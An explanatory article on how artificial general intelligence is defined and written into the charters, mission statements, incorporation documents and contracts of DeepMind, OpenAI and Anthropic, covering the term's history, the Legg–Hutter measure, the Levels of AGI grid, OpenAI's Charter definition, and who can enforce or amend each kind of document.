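# AGI in the charters, mission statements and contracts of frontier AI companies

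## What AGI means, and what a charter, a mission statement and a contract can do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, as opposed to AI built for one job such as playing chess. Frontier AI companies are the firms that build the most capable systems. Three of them, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, have put AGI or something close to it at the centre of their stated purpose. OpenAI and its largest corporate partner, Microsoft, also made AGI a term of a commercial agreement worth billions of dollars. AGI has different meanings in these texts. Some of the texts bind nobody, while others give a shareholder, a business partner or a state official grounds to sue if a company ignores them.

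### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. He feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would destabilise any confrontation between rival powers. He used AGI to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations". Such systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain inside, as long as they could do work such as running a mine or planning a battle without people.

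Few AI researchers noticed this first use of the term, which caught on only after it was coined again independently a few years later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on human-level AI in about 2002 under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's "strong AI", which already had another meaning in philosophy and implied that existing systems were "weak". The new term also echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. The book and a conference series that began in 2006 spread the term among researchers.

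The book's definition has little in common with Gubrud's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, quotes it as saying that AGI systems have some self-understanding and self-control, solve varied problems in varied contexts, and learn to solve problems that they didn't know about when they were created. It doesn't compare these systems with people or mention work. So the term had two meanings almost from the start, one about replacing human labour and one about learning. Goertzel conceded in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that the term still had no precise definition that the field broadly accepted.

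### Three ways of defining it

Most current definitions of AGI are based on the range of a system's cognitive abilities, its economic performance, or its effect on society.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI by cognitive ability, as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide intelligence into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to ten points to a score out of 100, and a score of 100 is AGI. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a high score requires breadth, and even a system that outdoes every living mathematician gets only ten points for mathematics. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when the paper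 appeared, scored 57, with zero for storing new long-term memories.

Google DeepMind's researchers have used other measures. Their 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework ranks general systems by the share of skilled adults they match on most tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the levels as "Competent" at the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" for a system that outperforms everyone. Burnell and colleagues instead compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They report strengths and weaknesses across ten faculties and set no pass mark. A cognitive definition therefore depends heavily on the comparison group, as well as on the choice of tests.

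Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's 2018 Charter described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to hours, jobs or wages, and the definition sets no limit on what the systems may cost to run. It is also unclear whether "work" means the work people did in 2018 or the work they do when the definition is applied. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had already offered a tighter version as one of several descriptions of advanced AI. The system would have to perform, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages. Fixing the year is sensible because people whose jobs disappear tend to move into work that machines cannot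 yet do. Without a fixed list of tasks, machines might not reach "most work" for as long as people keep moving.

Critics object to the use of an economic measure as well as to its vagueness. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, single out OpenAI's wording and argue that it reduces scientific and social questions to economic metrics. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as "human-level" rather than "economy-level" AI, since a well-educated adult does not have the specialist know-how of every trade and a high score on their tests does not directly predict automation.

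The third approach is to define AI by its consequences rather than by comparison with people. Karnofsky, writing for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted the term to cover systems with large gaps in their abilities. An AI that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might transform the world even if it couldn't do many things that any adult can. Two of the technical advisers he thanked, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic, which uses "transformative AI" where other companies use AGI.

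In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found the comparison with the industrial revolution too loose and proposed three levels of change. These are deep change in one domain, as with nuclear weapons; change across the economy, as with electricity; and change in the whole course of civilisation, as with the industrial revolution. At every level, the change must be practically irreversible. This is a reasonable way to study history, but it gives late warning, because observers can confirm that a transition was irreversible only some time after it began.

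Whether AGI has arrived can depend on which of these definitions is used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based on task performance, but failed under the psychometric approach of Hendrycks and colleagues and under a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result was indeterminate under economic definitions because evidence that AI was substituting for labour was lacking. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another assessor might get a somewhat different pattern, but measures of such different things are unlikely to always agree.

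### Who can enforce each document, and who can change it

A mission statement on a website has the least legal force. The company can change it at will, and nobody can sue just to make the company pursue it. It may serve as evidence in another claim, such as fraud, but US courts tend to dismiss broad aspirations as "puffery", meaning sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on.

A voluntary charter contains more definite promises than a mission statement, and employees, donors and journalists can embarrass a company that breaks them. Its legal status is much the same, unless someone writes its terms into a contract or can show that they gave money because of it. The company can normally amend the charter alone. Including legal terms in a charter does not change its status. For example, a fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own, such as the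 duty that directors owe to their corporation and its stockholders. OpenAI declared in its Charter that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, but humanity cannot sue to enforce that duty.

Stronger obligations begin with the certificate of incorporation, the founding document a company files with the state. Directors must act within it, and stockholders can go to court if they don't. To change it, the board proposes an amendment and the stockholders vote. An ordinary company's certificate typically permits any lawful business and has no mission to enforce. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose certificate names a public benefit, which the directors must balance against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term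 benefit of ...", as quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). An existing company can become a PBC by amending its certificate in the usual way, as the online legal casebook H2O explains. Since 2020, Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, has by default required only a majority of the shares for a company to become a PBC or stop being one.

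Accounts differ on how much PBC status requires of directors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes Anthropic as "required" to balance its mission against shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* makes a weaker claim, that PBC status makes such balancing "legally permissible" but does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders. Delaware law does require directors to strike a balance, but it assigns no weights, and an informed and disinterested decision will normally satisfy it. Outsiders may also have little information about how a PBC pursues its public benefit, because the Delaware Code requires only a statement to stockholders every two years, which the company need not publish unless its own certificate or bylaws require it.

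The right to sue is also narrow. Under the provision in Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023), stockholders can sue over the balancing duty only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of stock if that is less. In a private AI company worth $500 billion, a 2% stake would be worth $10 billion. Listing the company on a national exchange would therefore let many more investors sue, but people who own no shares still could not.

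A nonprofit's charitable purpose is harder to abandon, because a nonprofit has no owners who could agree to drop it. Its directors must use its money and property for the purpose in its founding documents. The state attorney general enforces that duty on the public's behalf. Donors can enforce it only in limited circumstances, and ordinary citizens generally cannot. A board may amend the wording, but it will often need approval from the attorney general or a court to redirect assets the nonprofit already holds. Nonprofit control extends this arrangement to a for-profit company. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, so it can in principle overrule the investors. Much depends on how firmly officials hold to the terms they have accepted. One commentator told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their October 2025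 agreement should the company's structure get in the way of a share sale.

A commercial contract can be far more exact, and it is often secret. Either party can sue the other for breach, outsiders rarely can, and the parties can rewrite the terms whenever both agree. Two kinds of term recur in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. An intellectual property licence is permission to use technology that someone else owns, for a set time and on set conditions, and it may be exclusive. A revenue share is a percentage of one company's sales income that it pays to another, whether or not it makes a profit. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the public wording of both. As of April 2026, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total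 cap. Aguilera Briones points out that the two companies could renegotiate the effect of AGI between themselves, whereas a government that adopts someone else's definition has no comparable power to negotiate.

A securities prospectus describes a company and its risks to people who may buy its shares. It is part of a filing that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reviews before a public offering. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a draft of this filing. The company writes the prospectus and must correct it if material facts change before the sale. Both the SEC and investors can sue over materially false or misleading statements, but they can enforce only the accuracy of the prospectus. A company that states its mission in a prospectus and later drops it may have to tell investors, but the prospectus does not oblige it to restore the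 mission.

### What a contractual trigger needs

A trigger is a term under which rights or payments change once something happens. Businesses use them routinely. A firm that buys a smaller one may, for instance, promise the sellers an extra payment if the business prospers after the sale. To work, the promise needs five parts:

1. An event, meaning the development that the parties care about. Here it is the success of the business.
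2. A test for whether the event has happened, such as audited sales above $50 million within two years. People who disagree about what counts as prospering can still read the same figure.
3. Someone who decides whether the business has passed the test, perhaps the buyer's accountants.
4. A consequence, in this case the extra payment.
5. A way to settle disputes, such as an appeal to an independent accountant, an arbitrator or a court.

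When a contract term depends on AGI, the test for AGI is the hardest part to write. Assessors can run a cognitive test before a system goes on sale, but the parties must first agree on the tasks, the human comparison group and the pass mark. An economic test can use company accounts, but these appear late and also reflect prices, competition and marketing. A test of social effect would probably come too late to govern a payment. The parties can choose a more convenient substitute, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly did in 2023 with a threshold of about $100 billion in profit. A company might then pass the test without having built AGI, or fail it despite having done so.

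Who decides whether AGI has been reached matters more when the test is vague, because the decider may have a stake in the answer. If AGI ends a partner's licence, the developer may gain from declaring AGI early and the partner from denying it. Aguilera Briones proposes auditing any definition of AGI for this kind of problem by asking who wrote it, who benefits from a given verdict, who certifies the result, whether anyone outside checks the result, and who may revise the definition.

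If a contract doesn't say who decides whether something counts as AGI, a judge may have to decide, based on the wording, the parties' evident intentions and the testimony of opposing experts. A voluntary promise usually can't be taken to a judge. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to help a rival project that is close to AGI. The Charter suggests a test for closeness but doesn't say who applies it or how to settle disputes, so in practice OpenAI decides.

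## DeepMind's aim to solve intelligence, from 2010

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the aim of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video-game designer, became the plan's main public voice. Legg, who had earlier suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, contributed a mathematical theory of intelligence. The founders wanted to build one general learning system and apply it to problems in medicine, energy or physics, instead of designing separate software for each.

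Few investors in 2010 wanted to fund an attempt to solve intelligence, because most people considered AI a dead end and the plan had no obvious product. Shortform (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby, credits Luke Nosek of the venture capital firm Founders Fund with championing the investment. Peter Thiel, who co-founded the firm, encouraged its partners to back ideas that others dismissed, since the largest returns in venture capital tend to come from improbable bets. DeepMind's aim, which *Book Review: The Infinity Machine* calls "outlandish" for its time, may therefore have helped it raise money from Founders Fund. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, so his history probably relies a good deal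 on Hassabis's memory of the period.

### Intelligence as a single quantity

"Solving" intelligence makes sense only if intelligence is one thing rather than a loose collection of skills. Legg had argued for this view before DeepMind existed. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

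They then expressed the sentence mathematically. An agent (anything that acts) and an environment (whatever it acts on) take turns. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In chess, the observation is the position on the board, the action is a move, and the agent earns the reward by winning. The framework comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error, and DeepMind built much of its early work on it.

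An agent's universal intelligence is the reward it can expect across all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, or more exactly a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
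- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed "reference machine".
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- $\sum$ means that the weighted rewards from all the environments add up to the score.

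Suppose an environment gives a reward only when the agent's latest action differs from the one before. A short program can describe this environment, so it carries a relatively large weight. An agent that alternates between two actions collects all the available reward, while one that acts at random gets about half. Legg and Hutter point out that a basic learner, which tracks only how much reward each single action has brought, will miss the pattern. A learner that also tracks its previous two actions will find it, and will generally score higher in other environments for the same reason.

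An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that could have produced its observations so far, favours the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. On this view, "solve intelligence" has a fairly exact meaning, which is to approximate AIXI on real computers.

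Nobody can calculate the score, however. To measure an environment's complexity, one would have to try every program in order of length to find the shortest one that describes it. Some programs never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. Researchers can find ever shorter programs that work, but in general they cannot prove that they have found the shortest, because a shorter one that is still running might yet produce the right description. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason.

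Legg and Hutter accepted this in exchange for a clean definition. They compared intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passed a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They argued that it is better to define the ideal and keep improving the tests. A company that defines AGI by a fixed list of benchmarks has the same problem, because developers can build systems to do well on those benchmarks.

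Legg then looked for a practical version. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated random programs in a programming language with eight symbols and used each program as an environment. An agent interacted with each one for a fixed number of rounds, and they averaged its rewards. Random sampling produces short programs more often, so simple environments counted for more. To handle programs that never stop, they discarded any that needed more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also ran every program a second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

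This made the measure usable but exposed its dependence on the choice of language. A language designed for lists makes list problems short to write, and so gives them more weight. In theory the choice matters little for AIXI, but Legg and Veness expected it to matter for the limited agents that people can build. The preference for simplicity is also open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The environments people care about are not necessarily simple.

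Researchers still use the measure as a theoretical benchmark. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress in AI as a rise in an agent's hypothetical Legg–Hutter score. The theory explains why DeepMind's founders could think of intelligence as a single problem, but it does not specify what score would count as AGI or as solving intelligence. Legg and Hutter did not even know where a person would fall on the scale, and wondered whether people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

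### The terms of Google's purchase

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026). The sale strengthened Google's lead in AI, which OpenAI's founders set out to counter in 2015.

Press reports in 2014 described an ethics board as a condition of the sale. Google and DeepMind acknowledged the board but declined to name its members. In 2019, a person familiar with the deal told *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*. The contract reportedly prevented Google from unilaterally taking control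 of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind ever created. The same person said that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing.

No public text of the agreement confirms any of this. 9to5Google reported a rumour that all three founders were on the board, while Futurism said Hassabis and his original team controlled it. Both outlets were summarising the *1843* article, so neither is independent evidence, and the account of the contract still depends on an unnamed source.

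If the account is right, DeepMind had an AGI clause in a commercial agreement about five years before OpenAI and Microsoft did. The clause would have given the board control if AGI was created. No published account includes a test for AGI or identifies who would apply it, and both the board and Google would have had an interest in the answer. It is also unclear who could have enforced the contract, because Google owned DeepMind after the sale, and a parent company usually has many ways to discourage a subsidiary from suing it. The protection would have been stronger if the founders had signed in their own names, but the reports do not mention whether they did.

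Google's handling of DeepMind's hospital work suggests how much control it had over DeepMind's ordinary products. DeepMind started a health division in 2016 to streamline hospital operations and monitor patients. Two years later, Futurism reports, Google absorbed the work into its new Google Health division with little notice to DeepMind or the hospitals. Unnamed sources told *1843* that the move caused resentment among DeepMind's staff. The move is hard to reconcile with a broad veto over DeepMind's intellectual property, but it would fit an agreement whose strongest terms applied only to AGI.

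In October 2017 DeepMind also announced a research unit to study the effects of new technologies on society, according to *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017). Unlike the ethics board, this unit was public from the start, but its job was research, and DeepMind did not announce any authority for it over AGI.

### The attempt to gain independence

DeepMind's managers also wanted a different legal structure for the company as a whole. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarises a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report that they had negotiated with Google for years and failed. They had proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, the managers thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the systems they hoped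 to build. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021.

Unlike DeepMind's slogan and its reported contract, a nonprofit-style structure might have given outsiders the power to enforce the company's purpose, depending on the details. A partial spin-out that left Alphabet with most of the shares would have changed less.

The Journal also reported that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. This appears to reverse the arrangement *1843* described two years earlier, in which the founders reportedly had seats on a board that would control AGI. The two reports may concern different boards, and neither company has explained how they relate or said publicly whether the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement is still in force.

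The outcome is much better documented than the negotiations. DeepMind had sought more distance from Google, but in April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, the company's other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis. The merger put DeepMind at the centre of Google's AI business. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) presents it as an effort to speed up Google's progress and keep the company from falling behind.

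The wording of the mission changed over the same period. In the early 2020s, DeepMind's website described the mission as solving intelligence in order to advance science and benefit humanity. After the merger, Google DeepMind's stated mission was to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. The newer wording no longer presents intelligence as something to be solved, and it does not mention AGI, although the surrounding text still presented AGI as an eventual result of the work. The newer mission is also easier to live up to, because a company can say it is building AI responsibly at any stage of its research, whereas "solve intelligence" implies that the work could be finished.

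### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's researchers made their definitions of AGI more specific. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) compared nine existing definitions and proposed a grid that ranks systems against people. This departs from earlier work by Legg, a co-author. In 2007 he and Hutter rejected scores that rank a system against people, as IQ does, because machines might exceed people by orders of magnitude.

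Its rows compare a system's performance with that of skilled adults, which for English writing means people who are literate and fluent in English. Its columns show generality. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills or knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues gave approximate placements, mostly from September 2023:

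| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
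| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

The chatbots of 2023 were already "Competent" at writing short essays and simple code, but they fell short of that level on most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues classed them as "Emerging AGI". Deep Blue, which scores almost nothing on the Legg–Hutter scale, appears near the top of the grid's narrow column, but its position there has no bearing on general intelligence.

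The grid shows how far apart existing definitions of AGI were. Morris and colleagues placed the definition in OpenAI's Charter at about the "Exceptional" level. They thought Legg's older description, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, fitted "Competent" better. By these estimates, a system could be AGI in Legg's sense two levels before it met the Charter's definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that the language models of 2023 were already AGI, which corresponds to "Emerging".

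Morris and colleagues credited the Charter definition with focusing on what a system can do rather than how it works, and with suggesting economic value as a measure. But some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. Because law or public opinion might also prevent a system from doing valuable work it is capable of, they argued that demonstrating the ability should be enough, without deployment.

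Morris and colleagues also separated capability from autonomy. OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", but they used a second scale for how people use a system, from no AI, through tools and collaborators, to fully autonomous agents. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people may choose not to allow it. If a company built AGI in Google DeepMind's sense but kept people in charge of every decision, the system would arguably fall outside OpenAI's definition.

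The grid is not a test, because Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%, and they wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers could keep adding tasks. Aguilera Briones notes that no fixed procedure governs such revisions, and that choosing benchmarks and certifying results remain linked to the laboratory that wrote the framework. He does not take this as evidence that Google DeepMind chose the "Emerging" label for strategic reasons. The grid also treats systems as either narrow or general, though a system that can do half of all office tasks fits neither column well. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this division and proposed five levels of generality instead.

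### The definitions of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, set out how the company would try to prevent severe harm from misuse and from systems that pursue the wrong goals. It focuses on "Exceptional AGI", the level at which a system matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues originally called this level "Virtuoso" and adopted the new name in a later version of their paper. It is much higher than "Competent", the level at which they had placed most older definitions. The higher level makes sense for a safety plan because Morris and colleagues expected many of the most extreme risks to emerge at the top two levels. It would be a poor reason to delay precautions, though, since systems well below it can still be dangerous in particular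 fields.

The 2026 measurement framework by Burnell and colleagues lists the abilities to test, one of the things the grid left out. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and a large sample of people, under the same conditions, and calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so the same model could get different results in different products.

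The result is a profile because a single average could hide a serious weakness. A system that beat the median person in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real settings, while one that fell below the median in even one would probably struggle in some. Even a system at the 99th percentile in everything would need more scrutiny, according to the paper, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. The comparison group is adults with a secondary education, many of whom have forgotten most of their chemistry. This is a less demanding standard than in the 2023 grid, which compared a system's chemistry with that of people who know the subject.

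Burnell and colleagues want the test questions kept private, so that systems cannot learn the answers in training, and an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. These measures would partly address the concern about a laboratory certifying its own progress. But the profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems. When they published it in March 2026, there were still no good tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and Google DeepMind was working with academic researchers to build them.

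## OpenAI's founding and its 2018 Charter

OpenAI's founders announced it as a nonprofit research company on 11 December 2015, three days after filing its certificate of incorporation in Delaware. Neither the announcement nor the certificate contains the term AGI. OpenAI had begun using the term publicly by April 2018, when it published a Charter defining it.

### The founding texts of 2015

In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its goal as advancing "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make money for investors. The closest term to AGI in the announcement, written by Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, was "human-level AI". They thought AI might, in the extreme case, match people "on virtually every intellectual task", but that it was hard to predict when. They hoped that by then OpenAI would be a leading institution able to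 put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests, but they did not promise that it would build such a system.

The founders were more direct in private. Much of their early correspondence is public because Elon Musk later sued the company over its mission, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the messages. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a mission, which was "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". Musk agreed. The collection includes only what the litigants filed and what OpenAI chose to publish, but it leaves little doubt that general AI was the aim from the start.

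The certificate of incorporation, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, is broader and vaguer. It gives the corporation's specific purpose as funding research, development and distribution of "technology" related to AI. The technology "will benefit the public", and the corporation will seek to make it open source (free for anyone to use and modify) "when applicable". This purpose covers narrow tools, such as a free spam filter, as well as general intelligence. The financial terms are firmer. The corporation does not exist for anyone's private gain, its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and if it closes, any assets left after its debts are paid must go to another charity or to a government.

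The bylaws made the directors the corporation's only members and gave the members the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. The board therefore chose its own successors, and nobody outside it could vote a director out for neglecting the mission.

OpenAI used the term AGI on its website long before the term appeared in its tax filings. Willison compared the mission statements in those filings year by year and found that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" replaced "digital intelligence" in 2021, and that AGI did not appear until the filing for 2024.

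OpenAI's founding announcement exists in two versions. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced it the same day, including a hope that AI would be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". OpenAI's page now reads "as possible", without "safely". Someone may have edited the page, or the press release may have differed from it from the start.

### How AGI entered the mission

When it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI stated on its website that its mission was to "build safe AGI" and spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. It called AGI the most significant technology people would ever create, but did not define the term.

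The Charter changed the mission from building AGI to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI would still try to build it, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve this outcome. Building AGI first would not fulfill the mission unless it benefited all of humanity. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines with real intelligence* (2018) nonetheless reported that OpenAI's mission would be developing AGI.

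Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter on 2 April 2018, about two months after Musk had left the board. It was almost identical to the published text, except that its definition of AGI referred to "economically-valuable creative work". Musk replied within an hour that it sounded fine, and OpenAI published the Charter the next week without the word "creative". The emails don't explain the deletion, but it significantly widened the range of work in the definition. Under the draft, a system might have qualified as AGI by outperforming people at research, design and writing, while the published definition also covers driving, cleaning, bookkeeping and building.

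Sutskever told The Next Web that running a strong technical laboratory had plenty of precedent, but that there was little for an organisation trying to make the long-term effects of AI go well. He also said that OpenAI had checked the principles with other institutions. On 18 April the company presented the Charter to the US Congress. Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director at the time, told a House subcommittee that the Charter "governs" how OpenAI approaches its mission (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*).

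### Taking the definition apart

Nearly every word of the Charter's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", leaves something open.

A program that takes a client's request, negotiates with the other side and files the papers is probably highly autonomous, while one that drafts contracts for a lawyer to check is not, however good the drafts are. OpenAI did not say where between these the cut-off lies, for example by stating how long a system must work without help. Because the wording uses the plural "systems", a thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one occupation, could together meet it, though few researchers would call any of them general.

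"Outperform humans" could mean beating the average worker, the best one or a whole firm. Morris and colleagues placed this definition near the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but the wording would also fit a system that beats the median. It is also unclear what counts as better performance. A translation program might make twice as many mistakes as a professional but cost a thousandth as much, and many customers would prefer it. Workers also use AI. If the comparison is with an accountant who has an AI assistant, each improvement in AI raises the standard AI has to meet.

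"Most" needs a unit. Suppose an economy has only three kinds of work, and an AI outperforms people at two of them:

| Kind of work | Share of all tasks | Share of all pay | Does the AI outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office administration | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| Driving and delivery | 30% | 20% | Yes |
| Specialist professions | 20% | 55% | No |
| **Total where the AI wins** | **80%** | **45%** | |

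This AI passes if "most" refers to tasks, because it can do 80% of them, but fails if "most" refers to pay, because those tasks account for only 45% of it. The results differ because the average specialist task pays about five times as much as the average administrative one. An AI that could do only the specialists' work would fail by tasks, with 20%, and pass by pay, with 55%. If two companies each built one of these systems, both could fairly claim to have reached AGI first.

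The phrase "economically valuable" arguably favours pay as the measure, but pay changes as AI spreads. Suppose that competition from the AI halves what people earn from administration and driving, while specialists earn as much as before. Of every $100 of original pay, $77.50 remains, and administration and driving account for $22.50 of that. The AI's score drops from 45% to 29% because the work it can do now makes up a smaller share of total pay, although its abilities have not changed.

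New kinds of work complicate the test further. OpenAI had just defined AGI by reference to the total of human work, and forecasters disagreed about whether that total would grow or shrink within two years. In his testimony, Clark gave Congress several forecasts of how many jobs automation would destroy and create. The World Economic Forum expected a net loss of about 5 million jobs by 2020, while the research firm Gartner expected a net gain of about half a million. Clark concluded only that there would be a lot of disruption, with some jobs automated and new fields created.

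Unpaid work is another gap. A nanny earns a wage for looking after a child, but a parent doing the same work earns nothing. If only paid work counts as economically valuable, an AI's score would change as families hired help or stopped hiring it. Economists usually value unpaid work by estimating what it would cost to hire someone to do it, but the result depends on the wage they choose. Including unpaid work would give much more weight to cooking, cleaning and care.

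Those are also physical tasks, which the Charter does not exclude. Google DeepMind's researchers later limited their levels of AGI to non-physical work. Under OpenAI's definition, software that outperformed every office worker might still not count as AGI until someone put it into capable robots, depending on how much of the economy's work is physical.

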